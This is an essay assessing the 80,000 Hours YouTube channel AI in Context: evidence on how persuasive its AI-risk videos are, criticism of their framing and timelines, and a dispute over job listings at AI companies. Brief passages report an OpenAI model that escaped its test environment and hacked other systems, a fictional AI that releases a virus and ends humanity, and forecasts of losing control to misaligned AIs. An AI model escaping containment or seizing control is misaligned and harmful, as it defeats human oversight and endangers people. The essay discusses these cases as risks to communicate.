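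Other studies have found effects ranging from large to almost none. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These people reported their own change of mind, which is weaker evidence than a difference between answers given before and after. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts articles on safety and found only a slight rise in concern, too small to distinguish from chance. Experts already have opinions, so a mass audience may be easier to persuade.

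Research on the book behind the channel's third video mostly shows how much the audience matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk and debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. The Observatory's participants gave an average of 20%, but for extinction alone. People who attend an event about such a book are unlikely to resemble the public, and the same may be true of people who click on the video.

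Campaigners have also begun to test the order in which an argument should make its points. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reported on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women that July and August. One narrative in favor of safety rules worked with all four groups. It began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then turned to future catastrophe. The AI 2027 video, by contrast, spends most of its time on the future. Dial tests record reactions from moment to moment, so they are useful for arranging a script, but they don't measure what anyone believes a month later.

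None of these studies tested an AI in Context video. When the channel's third video came out, Jacob Peacock, who has worked on research into documentaries about factory farming, commented on Messinger and Floyd's post. He asked whether the team had tested the video on audiences during production, and said he would like to see similar research on it. A simple study would show the video to a random half of a group and something unrelated to the other half, then question everyone again after a few weeks.

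### The missing outcome measure

The team would still have to decide what it hoped a test like that would find. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that its video program aimed to cause career changes, raise the status of relevant ideas and motivate people to act. It gave tables of results for its other programs, but for video it explained instead that it had not yet decided which metrics to prioritize.

A commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, responded to Messinger's retrospective that December. They admired the videos but asked what the team was evaluating them for, since having many people watch something "does not equal changing the path we're on". They said the published figures were fine if the goal was awareness, but the team should aim for comments if it wanted public discussion, and end the videos with a different request if it wanted political pressure.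 The commenter's own field had plenty of documentaries, and funders who wanted more, but no clear evidence that they helped animals cost-effectively. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is more optimistic about film and credits *The Day After*, *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Blackfish* with mobilizing the public, but these are among the most famous successes of their kind.

Messinger told the commenter they were basically right. The team had no end metric, she wrote, "so we don't know how much impact we're having!" She called this the team's biggest open question and hoped to share an answer within a quarter or two, but she does not appear to have published one by late October 2026. In its update for the second half of 2025, the charity reported about 181 new placements through its job board, based partly on a survey of 91 organizations, but gave no comparable figure for video.

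Career changes would be the hardest of the three aims to detect and perhaps the most valuable. If one view in a million led somebody into useful work they would not otherwise have done, the AI 2027 video would have led nine people into such work, at a cost of about $18,000 each. A survey of a few hundred viewers would almost certainly miss all nine. Asking people already in the field how they got there would make more sense, and Abramovitch found three who credited Miles's videos that way. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024, and it could publish how many of its applicants now mention AI in Context.

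## Disputes over the message and over where viewers are sent

Without data on what viewers believed or did afterwards, people have based their arguments on the videos and the pages they link to. Most of the debate took place on the EA Forum. One of the harshest critics there praised the AI 2027 video and objected only to what 80,000 Hours offers people once they are worried.

### Story against argument

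Forum commenter Matt Reardon wrote a critique of the AI 2027 video. As Messinger summarized it, his main complaint was that the video doesn't make an argument, and he thought the MechaHitler video did better. Viewers who doubt one premise of an argument can ask whether the conclusion still holds without it, but if one event in a story seems silly, they may give up on the rest. The MechaHitler video had an advantage because Grok really did post those messages, so the team only had to persuade viewers of what the incident meant.

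Another forum user, Clara Torres Latorre, showed the AI 2027 video to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. Torres Latorre remembered reacting to 80,000 Hours in much the same way, long before learning about effective altruism. The team had listed "too speculative" among viewers' complaints, but Torres Latorre had not seen the team respond to the substance of that complaint.

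YouTube's own figures are much more favorable. Of the votes on the video, 97.3% were likes, with 363,000 likes and about 10,000 dislikes. Even some of the suspicious comments were compliments, since a few viewers guessed that Floyd was AI-generated because he seemed too perfect. But only about one view in 24 led to a vote, and someone who thinks a video is hype can leave without voting. Torres Latorre's acquaintances had not chosen to watch, so they may be closer to the people the channel has yet to persuade, though there were only a few of them. Both reports could easily be true, since most people who choose the video could love it even if it puts off some of the others who see it.

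The recommendations are harder to interpret. Besides the two people in a Slack group who would recommend the video above anything else, someone who interviews important people told the team that AI 2027 was the one thing that had "cut through". These people already knew the arguments and were judging what would get somebody else interested. A story might do that well even if Reardon is right about what it lacks.

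The team seems to have accepted part of the criticism, since it built its third video around a complete argument. It told forum readers that this was not the only argument for concern. The video's interviewees disagreed about the book, so viewers heard some dispute over the argument as well as over dates.

It still told the book's story, though, in which an AI called Sable releases a virus. One forum reader liked the narration but could not work out how the virus stopped Sable's competitors, why it stopped at 10%, or what Sable was trying to achieve when humanity died out. If the point was that people would not understand a superintelligence's reasons, the reader wanted that stated. Viewers who are puzzling over the plot pay less attention to the premises.

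### Dates, China and fear

Messinger listed four common complaints about the AI 2027 video: that it was too speculative, was alarmist, framed events as the United States against China, and was too credulous about systems that are only "prediction tools".

The most detailed version of the first complaint came from a commenter on her retrospective, who thought the video left out three caveats. The forecast depends heavily on its authors' intuitions. Critics say the model's structure largely determines the dates, whatever data goes into it. And the forecast relies on a graph by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they would take a person. The commenter cited several writers who think the graph cannot support such predictions. Torres Latorre also complained that the forecasters had mostly ignored METR's own warnings about the graph.

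Floyd's long introduction partly answers the first caveat, because a record of good predictions is a reason to take someone's guesses seriously. It doesn't address the other two. Elsewhere, one of the forecasters responded to the worry that readers defer to anything that looks like serious research. He said he had tried to be clear about how "scrappy" the model was and could perhaps have added more caveats. Someone watching a board game on YouTube probably won't look up the caveats in the full forecast.

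The same commenter thought the video implied that most experts agree with its assumptions. In a 2025 survey by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, 76% thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale to AGI, and researchers polled in 2023 gave median dates 20 to 90 years later than the scenario's. Both surveys are old by the standards of this field, so they are weak evidence about whether the scenario is right, but they support the complaint because Floyd presented the views of a handful of interviewees as those of experts in general.

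The date was easy to misread. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, explained in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario is a modal story, meaning that it is more likely than any other single story. The median, the date with half the probability on either side, was nearer 2030 or 2031. The two differ because surprises can delay AI by much more than they can speed it up. A war or firm regulation might delay it by years, and many such events are possible, though each is unlikely. MIRI therefore expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast.

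On an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in January, Wiblin (2026) said that expectations of imminent AGI spread through the AI world in early 2025, but that in the second half of the year forecasts moved to later dates than before this happened. The AI 2027 video came out that July, around the time of the shift to later forecasts.

By late 2026 the forecast looked more plausible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo alongside Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. This timeline is close to the story he published in April 2025. He rejected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years. He said people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years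 unless companies slowed down substantially.

Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo differ mainly over the likelihood of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, better AIs use the same chips more efficiently to do AI research and so produce still better AIs, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

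Most of the scenario's plot takes place in 2027, so in early December 2026 nobody could yet say whether it would come true. But a 10 to 20% chance from the slower of the two forecasters is enough to make the subject urgent. Patel reported that the two did not think their probabilities were very far apart, and that both thought the world needed a plan either way. The charge of speculation therefore applies much more to the scenario's date than to the claim that superintelligence might come soon. It is less clear whether superintelligence would go badly. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how reassuring it is that today's models are mostly nice.

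The complaint about credulity has held up least well. For example, *Superintelligence?*, a critique of AI 2027 by someone who had watched a video about it, called the project "wildly speculative and a tad bit dramatic". It doubted that the world would end in two years, which is a fair objection to the date. But it also expected AI to plateau soon, because more data and computing power would bring only marginal gains. Even Erdil, who does not favor short timelines, now expects AIs in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

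Viewers who disliked the contest with China had a point, since the committee's decision depends on how close China is. Kokotajlo does not want that race. He and Erdil agreed that if the world will need a treaty on superintelligence, the United States should stop antagonizing China. The later plan from Kokotajlo's group is based on a deal between the two countries. But a typical view lasts about nine minutes, so many people will have seen the start of the race without hearing Floyd's closing discussion of what to do about it.

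Some people who otherwise liked the video were bothered that it frightened viewers without telling them what they could do. One forum commenter compared it to climate campaigns that announce the end of the world by 2030. The commenter felt dread at having nothing to do, and thought this would be worse for the young people who watch YouTube, some of whom will not finish college until after 2027. They wanted later videos to include practical steps. But another viewer, who had avoided AI 2027 for the sake of their mental health, found that Floyd's manner got them through the dark parts.

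Toning down the extinction scenes might not satisfy everyone, since viewers also accused the MechaHitler video of fear-mongering even though it covers something that had already happened. On LessWrong, a reader of Messinger and Floyd's announcement asked how the team decided how "doom-y" to sound to newcomers. The team also has to decide what to offer frightened viewers. At the end of 2025, Messinger wrote that the team wanted viewers to do something but was not sure what.

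### The job board

80,000 Hours already offered careers as one answer to that question. When the AI 2027 video came out, 80,000 Hours directed newsletter readers to the scenario authors' suggestions and to its own hub for careers in AGI. An academic on the EA Forum described following a prominent careers link from the video to the job board, where three of the top five listings were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The charity has an article on whether to work at such companies, but the academic took longer to find it.

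A viewer could get from a video in which an AI company brings about human extinction to a vacancy at an AI company in two clicks. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who thought the video was good, asked why 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at AI companies at all. He said he saw dozens, including some in lobbying and some in capabilities, the work of making AI more powerful. He thought even the safety jobs were "safety-washing", which lets a company look responsible without slowing it down.

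Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, told Miller on the forum that the board does not post capabilities roles at the leading AI companies and tries to list only jobs that can really contribute to safety (*All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*). He admitted that the staff make mistakes and asked which listings Miller had in mind.

A commenter called Jason was more worried about what a listing implies. The board's tagline describes its jobs as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems, so a reader will assume that doing the job well does good. If the charity was really listing a harmful job so that someone who would do less harm could fill it, it would have to say so very clearly, and Jason doubted that a public job board could. He compared it to someone who deplores prisons but advertises prison guard jobs as a way to advance social justice.

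Barnes replied that the board would not post such a role, because the idea was "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It also would not post a job that someone had to do badly in order to do good. He said that in principle it might list a role in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a user of the board would make it better, because its users typically know the ideas of effective altruism. He could not think of an actual case. This exception makes much more sense for people who have spent months reading the charity's articles than for someone who has just come from YouTube.

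80,000 Hours' past job listings at AI companies also gave critics some support. In February 2024, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours wrote that working at a leading AI company could be the best step for some readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing those roles. That summer, after news about OpenAI's treatment of its staff, Barnes wrote that he no longer trusted the company to prioritize existential safety. 80,000 Hours restricted its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, and said it did not necessarily recommend other jobs there. Barnes maintained that listing a job does not endorse the employer. Forum user Raemon answered that many readers, perhaps most, would see it as an endorsement.

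The academic focused on what happens to people after they are hired. The academic argued that some safety research, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, had helped companies ship products, and that policy staff had made companies seem more trustworthy than they were. The academic had written a report with OpenAI researchers and come to trust the company more. At the same time, without those researchers' knowledge, OpenAI's leaders were adding contract clauses to take away the equity of anyone who criticized the company after leaving. The academic said almost everyone concerned about safety had since left OpenAI, including everyone there who worked on the report. Universities had also lost people who might have become independent critics, and funders had lost interest in supporting them.

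This evidence is mostly about one company, and some of it is anecdotal, as the academic acknowledged. Kokotajlo, one of the people who left, put 85% of his family's wealth at risk to be free to criticize OpenAI, which shows how hard the company could make it to speak out. But people listened to AI 2027 in large part because he had worked there, and the video's introduction relies on his reputation.

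The academic did not say that nobody should take these jobs, only that doing good inside such a company takes skill, sophistication and some experience. A mass video will mostly send people who are young and have little of any of these. If 1% of viewers considered changing career, the academic reckoned, tens of thousands would pass through the same links. The proposed fixes were modest:

- keep company jobs out of the top listings in the week a video comes out;
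- flag these jobs as high-risk, or put them in a separate category;
- send people to them through the article on working at AI companies, or show the two together;
- ask applicants to complete a short survey first, as some brokers do before selling a risky investment.

The charity could easily make these changes to its job board without deciding whether Miller is right. They would not satisfy him or settle his disagreement with a commenter called JackM. Miller doubts that anyone can keep a superintelligence aligned in the long run, and if nobody can, safety research at these companies only gives false comfort. JackM thought alignment was possible, perhaps by using each generation of aligned AI to help oversee the next, and wanted people who cared about safety to take jobs that somebody would fill anyway.

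In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) extended the accusation to the wider movement, arguing that effective altruists had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. A charity that warns the public about these companies while helping to staff them is open to this criticism, however carefully it chooses the jobs it promotes.

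For the third video, the team built a new landing page and tried harder to make the next steps clear, which it thought it could have done better before. The page sorts visitors by whether they need more context, more skills or a list of opportunities. One forum reader liked the video but asked for things to do outside a career in AI safety, such as places to donate or ways to meet people, or at least an explanation of why learning more was so important. That seems reasonable, because most people who watch a popular video will not change careers.

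### Millions of viewers or a few recruits

In its newsletter, 80,000 Hours said the AI 2027 video was worth watching for anyone considering a career in reducing AI risk, but also that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation. Involving the public requires a far larger audience than recruiting, which can succeed with a few hundred of the right people.

Some supporters wanted to go further toward the second goal. When the video had about 800,000 views, an AI safety group in Berlin suggested channels in other languages and offered to help with German. It pointed out that the science channel Kurzgesagt has about two million subscribers each in German and Spanish. But in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, the team said it still had work to do on the value of each view and on "targeting our preferred audience".

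Messinger's argument for a broad audience is that most viewers would never have found 80,000 Hours on their own. One risk is that many of them will then be unable to find a job in the field. In another forum discussion, Barnes explained why well-qualified people struggle to get jobs even though the charity says the work needs more people. Many lack the specific background, he wrote, and organizations may not have enough managers to take on more staff. A commenter compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over a city and runs out of jackfruit after 50 customers. Barnes has also said that the world's problems need more people even if the movement's own organizations don't, and that almost all the jobs where people can do a lot of good are outside those organizations.

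This is a good reason for viewers to look beyond the movement, but it doesn't make the openings easier to find. Barnes estimated that the movement makes more than 80% of its senior hires without advertising the job publicly. Someone who learned about AI risk from YouTube won't have the contacts to hear about those jobs.

Other people worry about how a mass audience affects the effective altruism movement. *The soul of EA is in trouble* recounts its author's talk at a retreat, where the author expected hard questions about which interventions work best. Instead, someone asked whether any charities work at all, and most of the other sessions were about AI. This example involves retreat attendees rather than YouTube viewers, but a channel that brings people in through AI alone could well produce more audiences like this one.

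In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) wanted the charity's web team, which she runs, to keep teaching the ideas and ways of thinking that have been central to effective altruism as part of its work on AI. She was speaking for herself, not the charity. Her approach suits people who will read a career guide, but it is much harder to carry out in a nine-minute video for strangers. It could also give job board users some of the background that Barnes assumes they have.

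Stien, the commenter from Animal Charity Evaluators, asked whether short timelines to advanced AI make slow, expensive videos less useful than many quick, cheap posts in well-chosen places. Messinger had no strong view on when advanced AI would arrive. She thought the team should average at least one video every three months, but was not yet sure whether it should try to make one a week.
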